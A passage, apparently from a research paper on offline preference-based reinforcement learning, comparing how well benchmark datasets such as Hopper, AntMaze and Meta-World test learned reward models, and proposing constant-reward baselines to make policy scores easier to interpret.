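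Scores on Hopper medium-replay vary with the reward, from 12 to 85, but much of that range may depend on whether the rewards are positive. A dataset can therefore be very sensitive to a constant offset in the reward and still be a weak test of how credit is assigned within a segment.

AntMaze is a better test. On one large-maze dataset, policies scored 44 with the true reward, 20 with Preference Transformer's, 6 with the sum model's and 0 with the LSTM's, so imitating the data was not enough. Success on many Meta-World tasks also depends on the reward. On lever-pull, policies trained with the sum model and 100 labels succeeded in 98% of attempts, while those trained with a reward based only on closeness to an expert demonstration never succeeded. Gao, Shi and colleagues ran their Meta-World experiments on the offline dataset introduced with LiRE, which was designed to make differences between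 learned rewards visible in the policy scores.

Training control policies on constant rewards of +1, 0 and −1, with the same algorithm and settings as for the learned rewards, would make scores on any of these datasets easier to interpret. If one of these policies scores 105 on Walker2d medium-expert, a learned reward's 110 is only a small improvement. If none scores above 10 in a large maze, a learned reward's 42 there is good evidence that the reward contains useful information about the task.
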